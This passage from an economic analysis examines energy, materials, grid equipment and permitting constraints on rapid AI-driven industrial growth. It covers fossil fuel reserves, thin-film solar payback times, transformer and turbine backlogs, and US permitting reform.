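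The size of that penalty is uncertain. In an earlier run in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, panels without batteries reduce growth from 0.79 to 0.61 a year, a loss of about a quarter, compared with more than half in the other run. Both runs use the 2017 tables, so the results seem to depend considerably on how the model prices solar farms and replaces fuel.

### How far fossil fuels could go

An economy could put off the switch by burning more fuel. Unlike copper, fuel is gone once industry has used it, so each doubling needs a new supply. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much fuel went into making the world's present buildings and equipment.

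| Fuel | Extracted so far | Still recoverable | Used to build today's capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil (billion barrels) | 1,572 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Natural gas (trillion cubic metres) | 150 | 790 | 38 |
| Coal (billion tonnes) | 400 | over 9,600 | 130 |

Doubling the capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels of oil, including what vehicles and chemical plants used in the meantime. That would leave 500 to 800 billion barrels, but the next doubling would require at least 1,000 billion. Oil could therefore support roughly one doubling. The equipment needed per barrel would double as drillers moved to harder deposits.

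This estimate is rough, because nobody records how much oil goes into building things. Running out of cheap oil would also be less abrupt than the figures suggest, since commercial plants already make liquid fuel from coal and gas. In Binder's model, making oil and gas extraction five times as capital-intensive reduces growth from 0.79 to 0.58 a year, which still allows a doubling every 14 months.

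An economy ten times the present size would require about 675 trillion cubic metres of gas, most of what remains. Gas could thus support about three doublings, by the end of which extracting the same amount of gas would take three to four times as much equipment.

**Coal.** There is enough coal in the ground to expand today's capital even tenfold, although miners would have to dig deeper. Climate damage would become a problem before the coal ran out. Building nine more copies of today's capital, at 130 billion tonnes of coal each, would take about 1,200 billion tonnes. Burning that much would release roughly 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, enough to warm the planet by about another degree Celsius. If coal also had to replace the oil and gas that went into today's capital, the warming would be more than twice as large.

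Climate damage will therefore limit coal use only if governments decide that it should. A country racing a rival might accept the damage, and if its energy supply doubled every year, it would need coal for only three or four years to expand that supply tenfold.

### Reactors or solar farms

Binder models the alternatives by replacing the whole American grid with one technology at a time, using official cost projections. Electric motors waste less energy than engines, so each unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel, but electricity demand rises by 42 percent. The table converts Binder's growth rates into doubling times in months, excluding construction delays.

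| Grid | 2023 costs | 2030 costs | 2035 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar without storage | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 22 | 18 | 17 |
| Wind | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Nuclear | 17 | 17 | 16 |

With present fuels, a doubling takes ten and a half months. Binder expects that, at today's costs, an electrified economy would take closer to two years than one year to double.

At 2030 costs, adding four hours of battery storage lengthens the doubling time from about 12 months to 18, and four hours would not last through a night. If each further four hours added another six months, 12 hours of storage would bring the doubling time to about two and a half years. Some factories could shut down at night instead, but their machines would then be idle for half the day, and the fast growth rates are based on machines running almost constantly.

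Nuclear plants need little storage, so on these figures they beat solar power with batteries until the mid-2030s, but they take much longer to build. At a growth rate of 0.5 a year, a five-year construction time with evenly spread spending has the same effect as making the reactor 3.5 times as expensive. For a solar farm that takes six months, the effect is equivalent to a cost increase of only about 13 percent. Factory-built small reactors might narrow the gap. Until they do, a mixture looks best, with solar farms providing most new power and existing gas and nuclear plants supplying electricity at night.

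Solar power also has the advantage that factories can make more panels. *Climbing the Energy Ladder* (Lemoine, 2025) adds energy to a standard model of economic growth and asks which sources could keep output per person rising without new inventions. In the model, coal can at best hold output per person steady. But if robots and energy are used to make both solar panels and more robots, the stocks of panels and robots can grow together indefinitely, provided the panels produce enough energy relative to what is needed to make them.

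The result supports Binder's picture of machines that copy themselves, but it gives only a condition for growth, not its speed. People still do part of the work in the rest of Lemoine's economy, so output grows more slowly than energy. The conclusion about coal also depends partly on human miners, whom robots could replace.

Some energy analysts fear that solar power returns too little energy to support a modern society. Studies that Lemoine cites put the necessary return at about 1 to 15 times the energy invested, and two of them estimate that a complete renewable system would return about 5 times what was invested. A panel that takes one year to generate the energy used to make it, and lasts 25 years, returns that energy 25 times, but storage and backup equipment lower the ratio. Fast growth depends more on how soon the energy comes back than on the total. A panel that returned its energy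 five times within two months would support faster growth than one that returned it 25 times over 25 years.

### A power system built to last one year

Solar farms contain so much glass, aluminium and steel because they have to survive outdoors for decades. Most of that durability would be wasted if the energy supply doubled every few months, so Binder has sketched a system that lasts one year and uses as little material as possible. The AI model Claude helped with the design, and nobody has built it.

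The panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which machines would unroll over the ground and staple down. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as a glass panel. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light so strongly that each layer needs to be only half a micrometre thick.

At a sunny site, sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre over day and night. A film that converts 25 percent of it, and loses a fifth of that to dust, heat and wiring, delivers 40 watts. Making a square metre takes 4.08 megajoules, so the film pays back in

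4,080,000 joules / 40 watts = 102,000 seconds, or 28 hours

If the power has to travel 1,000 kilometres, the complete design has a payback time of 10.4 days: 1.8 for the panels, 2.0 for the batteries, and 6.6 for the cables, converters and transmission line. A high voltage keeps the line thin because the same power needs less current, but a longer line needs thicker wire to avoid losing more of the power. At 3,000 kilometres, the payback time is 28 days.

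For storage, Binder chooses iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into metal as they charge and turn the metal back into rust as they discharge. They return about 55 percent of the electricity, compared with 85 to 90 percent for lithium-ion batteries, so the system needs more panels. But iron ore costs almost nothing, and lithium-ion batteries contain about ten times as much material per unit of energy stored. Putting batteries beside the panels also allows a thinner transmission line, because it can carry a steady current instead of a midday peak. Over 1,000 kilometres, this saves so much metal that adding storage shortens the payback time from 12.3 days to 10.4.

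More efficient materials processing could cut the payback time to about three days at best, the thermodynamic minimum for this design. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice their minimum energy, and decades of engineering have barely reduced that ratio, so most of the saving has to come from using less material.

### From payback time to doubling time

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow energy supply to double in 7.2 days if factories took no energy to build, but they do. For example, an aluminium smelting pot takes about 2.6 terajoules to make, and the metal it produces each year has an embodied energy of 62 terajoules. After 16 days, the metal it has produced embodies as much energy as the pot itself.

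Over a working life of years, the energy used to build the pot would add little to the energy needed to make its aluminium. But in a fast-growing economy, most machines are new. At a growth rate of *g*, the average machine is 1/*g* old, which is 20 days if the stock grows by 5 percent a day. Spread over 20 days of output, the energy used to build the pot adds about 80 percent to the energy needed to make its aluminium.

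Binder adds up 36 such processes for the 1,000-kilometre system with storage. With *g* measured per day,

payback time in days = 10.4 + 154*g*

The growth rate *g* can be at most 1 divided by the payback time, and faster growth lengthens the payback time. The highest growth rate that meets this limit is 5.4 percent a day, at which the payback time is almost 19 days and the system doubles in 13 days.

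Delays further lengthen the time energy supply takes to reproduce itself. Refining copper takes about a week, and solar panels that robots finish installing at sunset produce no power until morning. Binder assumes that most factories take two to three weeks to build, and that those that run hottest take up to five because they have to warm up slowly.

| Design | Energy payback | Doubling time if factories are free | With factories | With factories and delays |
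|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the panels, no storage | 1.7 days | 1.2 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Next to the panels, with storage | 4.3 days | 3.0 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km away, no storage | 12.3 days | 8.5 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km away, with storage | 10.4 days | 7.2 days | 13 days | 16 days |

Factories make the most difference when users are next to the panels, because little other equipment has to be built and, without storage, the factories can run only in daylight. Even if each step in the supply chain adds as much as twelve days of transport and waiting, Binder finds doubling times between about ten days and a month.

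The building times, which Binder took from Claude's estimates, look much too short, since real plants take months or years to build. But longer building times would change the result less than one might expect. If every factory behind the 1,000-kilometre system with storage took 168 days to build, as Tesla's in Shanghai did, the same equations would give a doubling time of about a month. If every factory took two years, it would be nearly three months. Heavier factories would have a similar effect. Binder calculates that with the equipment today's industries use, the system would double in 32 days instead of 13, not counting delays.

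These figures describe the energy supply alone. Binder expects mining and smelting to keep up, but concedes that vehicles, robots and chips have longer supply chains and could be slower. The thin-film system would therefore mainly stop energy from being the slowest part of the buildout. It would do little in the first years, because engineers would first have to develop the film and build the first factories for it, and delivering the power would require equipment that is already scarce.

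### Missing technologies and scarce elements

Industry already mass-produces much of the system, including the plastic film, aluminium wire, steel towers, copper cable and silicon switches, but several other parts exist only in laboratories or in small numbers.

The perovskite film is the least certain part. Cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28 percent efficiency in the laboratory, but moisture damages them, and the design relies on a very thin aluminium oxide coating to keep water out for a year. Wind, hail and animals could also damage a film this light. Even if the whole system wore out after three months, it would already have produced almost nine times the energy used to make its materials. If the panels took ten times as much energy to make as Binder assumes, the system would still produce the energy used to make it in less than a month.

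The batteries use a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. A simpler catalyst would reduce the share of electricity the batteries return from 55 to about 50 percent, so the catalyst is a smaller risk.

Some elements would run short after a few doublings. World power use is now about 18 terawatts. Binder's estimates of the materials needed imply the following limits.

| Element | Main use | Known reserves | Power at which reserves run out | Doublings from today |
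|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | Light-absorbing layer | 0.19 million tonnes at most | 60 terawatts | 1.8 |
| Iodine | Light-absorbing layers | 6.3 million tonnes | 70 terawatts | 1.9 |
| Tin | Panel layers | 6.0 million tonnes | 480 terawatts | 4.7 |
| Nickel | Batteries | 140 million tonnes | 540 terawatts | 4.9 |

Copper reserves would last slightly longer. Reserves include only what miners can profitably extract now, so these limits are not fixed. Seawater contains vast amounts of iodine, though extracting it costs more, and known nickel resources are more than twice as large as reserves. Caesium is harder to obtain beyond current reserves, but perovskites can do without it. Tin is harder to avoid because it is in one of the two light-absorbing layers and in the layers that carry current out of the cell.

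Yearly iodine output would become a problem sooner than reserves. Enough film for 18 terawatts would contain 1.6 million tonnes of iodine, and the world produces only about 30,000 tonnes a year, so the first doubling would take about half a century of current production. As with copper, recycling would contribute little while the system was growing quickly.

### The limit from heat

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. If fuels, including nuclear ones, released 1 petawatt (1,000 terawatts), the extra heat spread over the Earth's surface would be

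10¹⁵ watts / 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres = about 2 watts per square metre

A petawatt of heat from energy use would have roughly two-thirds of the warming effect people have had on the climate so far. Today's energy use of 18 terawatts would reach a petawatt in under six doublings, and one more doubling would have about the same effect as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Nuclear reactors would release this heat even without any carbon emissions. They turn only about a third of their heat into electricity, so the economy would have just a third of a petawatt to use.

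Solar power differs because the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. A panel turns some of it into electricity, which later becomes heat, perhaps elsewhere, so total heating rises only if the panel absorbs more sunlight than the ground did. The difference is small on dark land but can be large in a bright desert. If sand reflects 30 percent of the sunlight and a panel reflects 10 percent, the panel absorbs an extra 40 watts per square metre, as much as the thin film delivers in electricity. Solar farms in such a desert would heat the planet about as much as fuels supplying the same energy, unless people made other surfaces more reflective.

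Covering all the world's land with solar film would produce about 6 petawatts, a little over eight doublings from today. Davidson and Hadshar at Forethought see room for energy use to grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold, or 10 to 13 doublings. The upper figure is about as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so people could not live on a planet that used that much. According to 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, waste heat is the hardest of the Earth's physical limits to engineer around and would eventually push industry into space. Moving only the solar panels there would not avoid the limit, because any power they sent to factories on Earth would still end up as heat.

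## Grids, transformers and turbines

A new power plant can't supply a factory until wires connect them. Interconnection, the approval and physical work needed to join a power plant or a large user to the grid, now often takes longer than building the plant. An economy that doubled its electricity supply every year or two would have to connect power plants far faster than any country does today.

### From application to first power

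Suppose a company plans a robot factory that will draw 200 megawatts, as much as a small city. It applies to the local utility, which checks whether there will be enough generation at peak demand. Engineers then simulate the grid to see whether the factory would overload any line or transformer, even after another major component had failed. If it would, the utility has to strengthen the grid and agree with the company on who pays. The factory also needs a substation, where transformers lower the voltage of long-distance lines to one it can use, and it sometimes needs a new transmission line.

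New power plants wait in a queue for a similar study, because each plant changes how power flows for those behind it. When one drops out, engineers may have to study the others again.

The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted 2,061 gigawatts (GW) of plants and storage in US queues for grid connection at the end of 2025, according to the American Public Power Association. This exceeds the country's entire generating capacity, but most of it will never be built. Of the capacity that developers proposed between 2000 and 2020, only 13 percent had started operating by the end of 2025, and 75 percent had dropped out. In 2025 the typical project needed well over three years to get a connection agreement and more than five to start operating.

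The wait to connect new power plants to the grid has begun to shorten. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) gives a median of 4.8 years for plants that opened in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5 for those opened in 2025. Projects that fail also leave the queue sooner, after a median of 21 months compared with 40 in 2024. AGI could shorten the wait further by rerunning the grid simulations within hours whenever a project withdrew. But developers also spend part of the wait finding land, lenders and customers, so faster studies would not eliminate it.

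Large users are now queuing for grid connections too. According to Clean Power Press (2026), the operator of the main Texas grid had requests for 226 GW in June 2026, up from 63 GW at the end of 2024, and data centres made up about 77 percent of the 2026 total. Many requests are probably duplicates, since developers often apply at several sites for one project. Still, the 86 GW under active review roughly equals the highest load the grid has ever carried.

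Buyers also have to wait for equipment. The cable figures in the table are from the IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures*. The figure for switchgear, the equipment that cuts off power when something fails, is from Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025).

| What a project waits for | Recent wait |
|---|---|
| Connection of a US power plant, from application to operation | 4.8 years |
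| Large gas turbine | 3 to 5 years |
| Large power transformer | 2 to 4 years |
| High-voltage cable | 2 to 3 years |
| Direct-current cable, for long distances | over 5 years |
| Switchgear | 10 months |

A developer can order a transformer during the grid study so that the two waits overlap. But most proposed plants never open, so ordering early is risky and few lenders will finance it.

### Long lines, and China's lead

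The IEA finds that permits are still the main cause of delay for transmission lines, especially in rich countries. Developers proposed SunZia, a line of almost 900 kilometres from New Mexico to Arizona, in 2006 but did not start building it until 2023. They scheduled about three years for construction. China's State Grid built a line almost four times as long, from Xinjiang to Anhui, between 2016 and 2019. It can carry 12 GW and cost about $6 billion. Three years is therefore a fair estimate of how long human crews need to build a very long line. Robots could shorten this by providing more crews to work on different stretches at the same time.

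China added about 540 GW of generating capacity in 2025, mostly solar and wind. The European Union added roughly 80 GW of solar and wind, and the United States about 50 GW of all kinds. American construction is speeding up, and Enverus' *2026 ISO Dynamics and Market Trends* identifies 95 GW under construction that could open in 2026. The gap in transmission is wider. China completes more than 30,000 kilometres of lines a year at 220 kilovolts or above, while the United States has recently completed well under 2,000 a year at 345 kilovolts or above. The different voltage thresholds explain only part of the gap.

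China's generating capacity grew by 16 percent in 2025, a rate that would double it in under five years. Its electricity use grew by only about 5 percent, partly because solar panels generate little electricity relative to their rated capacity. If the new plants run as many hours as existing ones, they will generate very roughly 800 to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, about a fifth of what the United States generates. At that pace, China could build the equivalent of the American power system in about five years without AGI.

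That makes Binder's range of four to five years for the first doubling of American utilities look physically reasonable. But the United States would need an equipment industry like China's to double them that fast, and it would have to build much of that industry first.

### Transformers

Transformers raise the voltage of electricity so that it can travel far with little loss, and lower the voltage again near the user. Each has copper coils around a core of grain-oriented electrical steel, which steel mills roll and heat until its crystals line up and it magnetises easily in one direction. Workers wind the coils of large units partly by hand, with paper insulation between the turns. The factory then dries the core and coils in a vacuum, fills the tank with oil and tests the transformer above its working voltage.

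Binder's figure of three months covers only this factory cycle. In a survey from the second quarter of 2025, American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power plant to the grid, according to Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*. In S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026), the head of Hitachi Energy, the largest manufacturer, gives waits of up to 40 months. Fayyaz's *24+ Month Lead Times* (2026) puts the typical wait for a large transformer before the pandemic at 7 to 14 months. This pre-pandemic figure is a better guide than Binder's to how long one customer would wait without a shortage, because it also covers custom design and the delivery of steel and copper.

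Patrick Tarver, a broker interviewed by Power Magazine, denies that there is a transformer shortage. He offers to deliver a standard substation transformer within 12 to 14 months of the buyer approving the drawings, and blames utilities for considering only suppliers they already know. He earns 12 to 15 percent on each sale, so he has an obvious incentive to say this. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives lead times of more than 12 months for most units and more than 24 for the largest, so Tarver's offer could be realistic for a standard unit but probably not for the largest ones. Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing* reports that buyers are turning to countries with spare factory capacity, including Turkey, South Korea, India and China.

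American buyers who want Chinese transformers face tariffs and limits on Chinese content in projects that receive federal incentives, so trade policy causes part of their wait. The government could drop these rules to speed up deliveries, but the spare foreign capacity would soon run out if every buyer wanted it.

Manufacturers are building more transformer factories. Hitachi Energy is spending $457 million on a plant in Virginia that should be the largest in the US by 2028. Rystad Energy expects almost 200 gigavolt-amperes of new manufacturing capacity worldwide in 2026. One gigavolt-ampere of transformer carries about 1 GW, but power usually passes through three or four transformers before reaching the user, so this capacity would support roughly 50 to 65 GW of additional supply a year. That is a large increase for an ordinary economy, but about an eighth of what China now adds.

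### Gas turbines

The hottest blades of a large gas turbine spin in gas hotter than their melting point. Foundries cast each blade from a nickel alloy as a single crystal, with narrow channels inside for cooling air. Few foundries can make these blades in large numbers, and jet engine makers want the same castings.

GE Vernova had 116 GW of turbines under contract in July 2026, up from 100 GW three months earlier, and was taking reservations for 2031, according to Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*. The company can make about 20 GW a year, so a simple estimate of the wait is

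backlog / yearly output = 116 / 20 = 5.8 years

Siemens Energy has a backlog of 69 GW of gas turbines and expects to deliver 15 to 16 GW this year. At that rate, the backlog would take about four and a half years to clear, but the company quotes a wait of only three years, according to *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026). Presumably some customers have booked turbines for later than the earliest available date, and output is still rising.

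Turbine makers are expanding cautiously. GE Vernova plans to reach 30 GW a year by 2030, but an analyst quoted by Jaffe expects it to do so only if future orders firm up. Mitsubishi aims to double its 2024 capacity without immediately trying to book twice as many orders. They have reason to be careful, since orders collapsed after American companies built more than 200 GW of gas plants around 2000.

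Gas turbines could not supply the first doubling of American electricity without a far larger expansion of turbine manufacturing. The doubling would require about 500 GW of plants running continuously. GE Vernova and Siemens Energy can together make about 36 GW of gas turbines a year, and steam turbines that use the exhaust heat can add about half as much again. At that rate, the two companies would need around nine years, even if all their turbines went to the United States.

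### What AGI and robots could speed up

AGI could relieve the shortage of engineers almost at once. It could replace custom transformers with a few standard designs and check castings for flaws. Robots could learn to wind coils, a skill that takes people years to acquire, and could run existing factories at night.

New factories would still take time. *Europe's Power Grid Challenge* (Daemers, 2026) reports that makers of cables and large transformers need three to four years to add capacity. Energy Storage Wire's *Eighty Weeks for a Transformer* reports waits of two to four years for the machines that make transformers. Electrical steel requires its own rolling and heating lines, and the United States has only one producer. Robots could build the factories, machines and steel lines at the same time, which might bring the first additional transformers within 18 months to two years, though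 this is only a guess based on how fast companies have built other urgent factories.

Turbine castings would probably take longer. A new foundry scraps many blades while it adjusts its process, and a flaw may show up only after thousands of hours at high temperature. An AI-run economy could avoid part of this wait by using simpler machines such as gas-burning piston engines, which need no single-crystal blades and are similar to the engines that car and ship engine makers already build.

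Manufacturers' fear of overbuilding would be the cheapest obstacle to remove. S&P Global reports $9 billion of commitments to address global shortages of grid equipment. A 1 GW data centre contains about $35 billion of AI servers at Binder's price. For about a quarter of that sum, a few large buyers could match the $9 billion and guarantee to buy whatever the new factories made.

### How AI companies get power now

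AI companies already avoid the grid when getting connected takes too long. In Patel's interview *China is killing the US on energy*, the engineer Casey Handmer describes how xAI set up its Colossus data centre in Memphis. It took over an existing building beside a gas pipeline and ran generators on trucks in the car park. Local authorities later licensed 15 turbines there with a total capacity of 247 megawatts. Handmer expects most very large electricity users to build their own power plants, as aluminium smelters once did.

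This works because electricity is only about a tenth of the cost of AI, by the estimate in the interview, so buyers can pay more for generators than a steelworks could. Early customers can also use up the limited supply of rented turbines, and Handmer says manufacturers have sold nearly everything they will make before about 2030.

A purpose-built plant takes longer. The utility Entergy is building three gas plants in Louisiana, mainly to serve Meta's Hyperion data centre. They will have a total capacity of about 2.3 GW and cost about $3.2 billion. State regulators approved them in August 2025, and Entergy expects to open two in 2028 and the third in 2029. The plants cost $1.4 billion per gigawatt, or 4 percent of the $35 billion price of the servers that a gigawatt can run. If power plants became three times as expensive, the total cost of such a data centre would rise by less than a tenth,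 while a year's delay would leave the servers idle.

Another option is to build beside an existing power plant. In 2024 Amazon paid $650 million for a data centre campus next to the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Federal regulators rejected a request to expand the direct supply, partly over who should pay for the grid. Amazon and the plant's owner then agreed on up to 1.9 GW, delivered through the grid. Such deals shorten the wait for one buyer but add no electricity, so other users eventually need a new plant.

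**Flexible demand.** Utilities build enough capacity for the few hottest or coldest hours of the year, and much of it sits idle the rest of the time. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could accept 76 GW of new demand if the new users cut their yearly consumption by 0.25 percent, with the cuts made at peak hours. A data centre could do this by pausing some of its work or switching to batteries. Four hours of batteries for a 100-megawatt site would cost about $80 million at $200 per kilowatt-hour, or roughly 2 percent of the price of its servers.

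**Existing lines.** Lines can carry more power on cold or windy days, when they lose heat faster, and utilities can put better wires on existing towers. The IEA estimates that such technical changes could free 450 to 700 GW of capacity worldwide, or 1,200 to 1,600 GW when combined with new rules, according to *IEA*, a page by CTC Global, which sells such wires. This would be a one-time gain, and even the larger figure equals only about three years of China's current additions.

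### Solar factories without a grid

A factory with its own solar farm needs no interconnection study and no long line. Suppose it draws a steady 100 megawatts at a sunny site, where panels average a quarter of their rated output. It needs 400 megawatts of panels, and 1,400 megawatt-hours of batteries to get through a 14-hour night. At $1 per watt for panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, the system would cost

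$400 million + $280 million = $680 million

Making up for energy losses, winter and cloudy weeks would require more panels, or a gas engine that seldom runs. This would cost at least five times as much per unit of power as the Louisiana plants, though the sunlight is free.

A data centre could afford a power system of solar panels and batteries, because it would add only about 20 percent to the price of the servers. For an aluminium smelter, a 100-megawatt system would cost almost four years of sales, because that much power can make about 58,000 tonnes a year, worth around $175 million at $3,000 a tonne. Smelters would do better beside a dam or a reactor, at least until panels and batteries become much cheaper.

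Smelters also cannot shut down overnight. Their pots hold molten salt and metal at about 960°C, and the contents start to freeze after several hours without power. In December 2016, a power failure of about five hours froze much of the Portland smelter in Australia, which took many months to recover. But a smelter can vary its power use by perhaps a quarter if it can closely control how fast the pots lose heat.

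Chip factories are even less tolerant of power cuts. A short interruption can ruin wafers that have taken weeks or months to process. Samsung's plant in Austin lost power during the Texas winter storm of February 2021 and took more than a month to return to normal. But a fab produces so much value per unit of electricity that its owner can easily pay for batteries and several kinds of backup.

Many other machines can wait for solar power. Mills that grind ore can stop and start, electric steel furnaces work in batches, and robots can charge at midday. An AI-run economy could give firm power to smelters and fabs and run the rest when solar or wind power is available. But idle machines slow growth too, so this would help most where the machines are cheap and use a lot of electricity.

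### How much a better site would save

A developer can avoid part of the delay by building in a different region. Texas mostly checks whether a plant can connect safely, then orders it to produce less when lines are full. Other regions often make a plant wait until the grid can carry all its output. The US Senate Energy Committee estimates that the Texas approach saves about two years. PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to parts of Illinois, now has a fast track that should take about 10 months from application to agreement, according to Energy Central. The fast track accepts at most 10 projects a year, but its schedule suggests that the studies do not need three years.

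The physical minimum for a single solar farm or factory that gets equipment ahead of other buyers is probably 12 to 18 months, most of it spent waiting for a custom transformer. American power plants now take nearly five years, so more than three of those years are due to the choice of site, local rules and the queue for equipment.

Even if every developer moved to Texas or generated its own power, they would still need transformers, switchgear and either turbines or batteries, and manufacturers are already short of capacity. Off-grid sites would need fewer transformers. Binder's estimate of four to five years for the first doubling of American electricity leaves out queues at suppliers, and building enough factories to make this equipment could plausibly add another year or two. Later doublings should be delayed much less, because transformers are a small part of the cost of a power system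 and their factories could multiply along with everything else.

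## Land, permits and political consent

Besides a grid connection, an industrial project needs permission to use the land it will stand on. The world has plenty of land in total. Binder's thin-film solar design delivers 40 watts per square metre at a sunny site, so supplying the 18 terawatts that people now use would take

18 × 10¹² watts / 40 watts per square metre = 450,000 square kilometres

This is about the area of Sweden, or 0.3 percent of the world's land.

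| Doublings from today | Power | Area of film | Share of all land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 terawatts | 450,000 km² | 0.3% |
| 3 | 144 terawatts | 3.6 million km² | 2.4% |
| 5 | 576 terawatts | 14 million km² | 10% |
| 8 | 4,600 terawatts | 115 million km² | 77% |

Today's solar farms leave gaps between their rows of panels and average closer to 10 watts per square metre of site. They would need four times as much land, so they would reach each of these shares two doublings sooner. Factories need far less land. The plants that Denain and Rivière describe for making ten million humanoids a year would have about 10 square kilometres of floor space.

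The Sahara could hold about 20 times the area in the first row, enough for a little over four doublings. But it has few ports, little fresh water and hardly any customers. Most land that has all three already has an owner, who may not want to sell, or whose neighbours may object. Each doubling takes as much new land as is already in use, so developers would have to ask more people for consent each time.

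Power lines are especially easy to block because they need every plot along the route. If a line crosses 500 properties and each owner has a 1 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all agree is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 percent. Governments therefore often let line builders force owners to sell, but the owners can usually contest the sale in court.

### How a project gets approved

In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the effects of a project before they approve it. The review does not itself grant or refuse permission, as the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* explains. Other laws, such as the Clean Water Act for building on wetlands, usually govern the permits.

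Most federal decisions need only a brief review. About 1 percent require a full environmental impact statement. The agency publishes a draft, collects public comments, answers them in a final version and then makes its decision. Opponents can sue afterwards. Projects on private land may need no federal review, but they still need state and local approval.

| Project | Who usually has to approve it | Common causes of delay |
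|---|---|---|
| Mine on federal land | Federal land agency, state water and air regulators | Full environmental statement, lawsuits over water |
| Factory on private land | Local zoning board, state air regulator | Rezoning and public hearings |
| Long power line | Utility regulators in each state, federal agencies whose land it crosses | Landowners, disputes over who pays |
| Data centre | Local zoning board, state air regulator | Opposition over electricity bills, water and noise |

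Court rulings can change which matters are federal and which are local. Willson (2026), in *The ‘time-consuming’ permits dozens of data centers are skipping*, reports that dozens of new data centres no longer need a slow federal permit because a court ruling narrowed the Clean Water Act.

### Review times and the American reforms

The White House says the average review of an energy project takes 4.5 years, a figure repeated in Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). The government's Council on Environmental Quality found the same average for full environmental impact statements finished between 2010 and 2018. But half of those took 3.5 years or less, and by 2024 the median had fallen to a little over two years. A 2023 law now sets a two-year limit for completing most full statements.

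In 2025 the government shortened some reviews much further by its own decision. The Interior Department's new emergency procedures gave its staff 28 days to complete a full statement on an energy or mining project. It approved the Velvet-Wood uranium mine in Utah, which needed only a shorter assessment, in 11 days. This was an easy case, because miners had worked the site before and the plan disturbed only about three acres of new ground.

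In *Seven County*, a 2025 case about an oil railway, the Supreme Court also narrowed what a review has to cover. It ruled that the agency did not have to study the drilling and refining at either end of the line. The environmental lawyer Bookbinder (2026), in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, notes that the justices also told lower courts to defer to agencies on how thorough a review should be.

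On 3 December 2026, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The SPEED Act, which the House had passed a year earlier, dealt with NEPA. The new act also covers water permits, endangered species and power lines, and it creates a legal category for the supporting facilities that mines need, according to the Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026).

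Anyone challenging a federal review now has 150 days to sue, instead of up to six years, and must have commented on the issue beforehand. A court that finds fault with the review can order the agency to correct it, but the project can go ahead in the meantime. Agencies have until June 2027 to rewrite their procedures.

Bookbinder, who opposes the law, doubts that the shorter deadline will matter much, because opponents already sue as soon as they can. The limit on what courts can order matters more for growth. Joule Post cites a 2025 study by the research institute Resources for the Future, which found that solar and wind projects with full statements took 53 months to start operating if somebody sued and 38 months if nobody did. Opponents probably sue over the most troublesome projects, so lawsuits may not have caused all of the 15-month difference.

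A delay slows growth most when it comes after a plant is built. In an economy growing at a rate of 0.5 a year, leaving a finished plant idle for 15 months slows growth as much as raising its cost by 87 percent. A law that lets construction continue during a lawsuit could therefore help growth considerably, even if it didn't shorten the lawsuit.

Governments can also stop projects they have already approved. In August 2025, the Interior Department halted Revolution Wind, an offshore wind farm that was about 80 percent complete. A judge let work resume a month later. Geman (2026) reports in *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* that the new act makes permits harder to revoke, a priority for renewable energy groups and Democrats.

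Bookbinder objected in October that the bill would also prevent regulators from tightening a project's permits later, even if circumstances changed. This would matter most in a fast-growing economy. If the number of factories on a river doubled every year, one factory could become 16 within four years, and a river that can absorb the waste of the first may not be able to absorb the waste of them all.

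### Europe and China

The European Union and China also set deadlines for approval, although the clocks don't all start at the same point.

| Place | Decision | Legal time limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Full environmental impact statement | 2 years |
| European Union | Permits for a mine with "strategic" status | 27 months |
| European Union | Permits for a refinery with "strategic" status | 15 months |
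| European Union | Permits for solar or onshore wind in a designated fast-track area | 12 months |
| China | Ruling on a full environmental report | 60 days after officials receive it |

China's time limit looks much shorter partly because it leaves out the time a company spends preparing the report. But China also has advantages in speed because the state owns urban land and can requisition rural land, and local governments earn money by leasing land to industry.

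Tesla saved time on its factory near Berlin in another way, by building most of it under provisional permits, on condition that it would restore the site if it failed to get final approval. That approval came in March 2022, about two years after work began, and the plant opened the same month. Companies in an industrial explosion would have more reason to take this risk, because a plant that opened two years early could earn enough to pay for several that had to be demolished.

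Public opposition can still move a project in China. In 2007, thousands of people marched in the port city of Xiamen against a planned chemical plant, and the authorities moved it down the coast to Gulei.

### Opposition to data centres

American opposition to data centres grew quickly in 2026. In the November midterm elections, voters passed more than 40 local measures to pause or restrict construction, including at least 17 outright bans (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026, *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law*). New Democratic governors in at least nine states had campaigned on pausing construction or setting conditions such as using renewable energy. In a September Pew Research Center survey, about three in five Americans said they would not want a new data centre in their community.

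The monitoring group Data Center Watch counted at least 106 projects, worth about $198 billion, that opposition blocked or delayed in the first half of 2026. The loss of computing capacity will be smaller than the combined capacity of these projects, because some are only delayed and developers may build others elsewhere.

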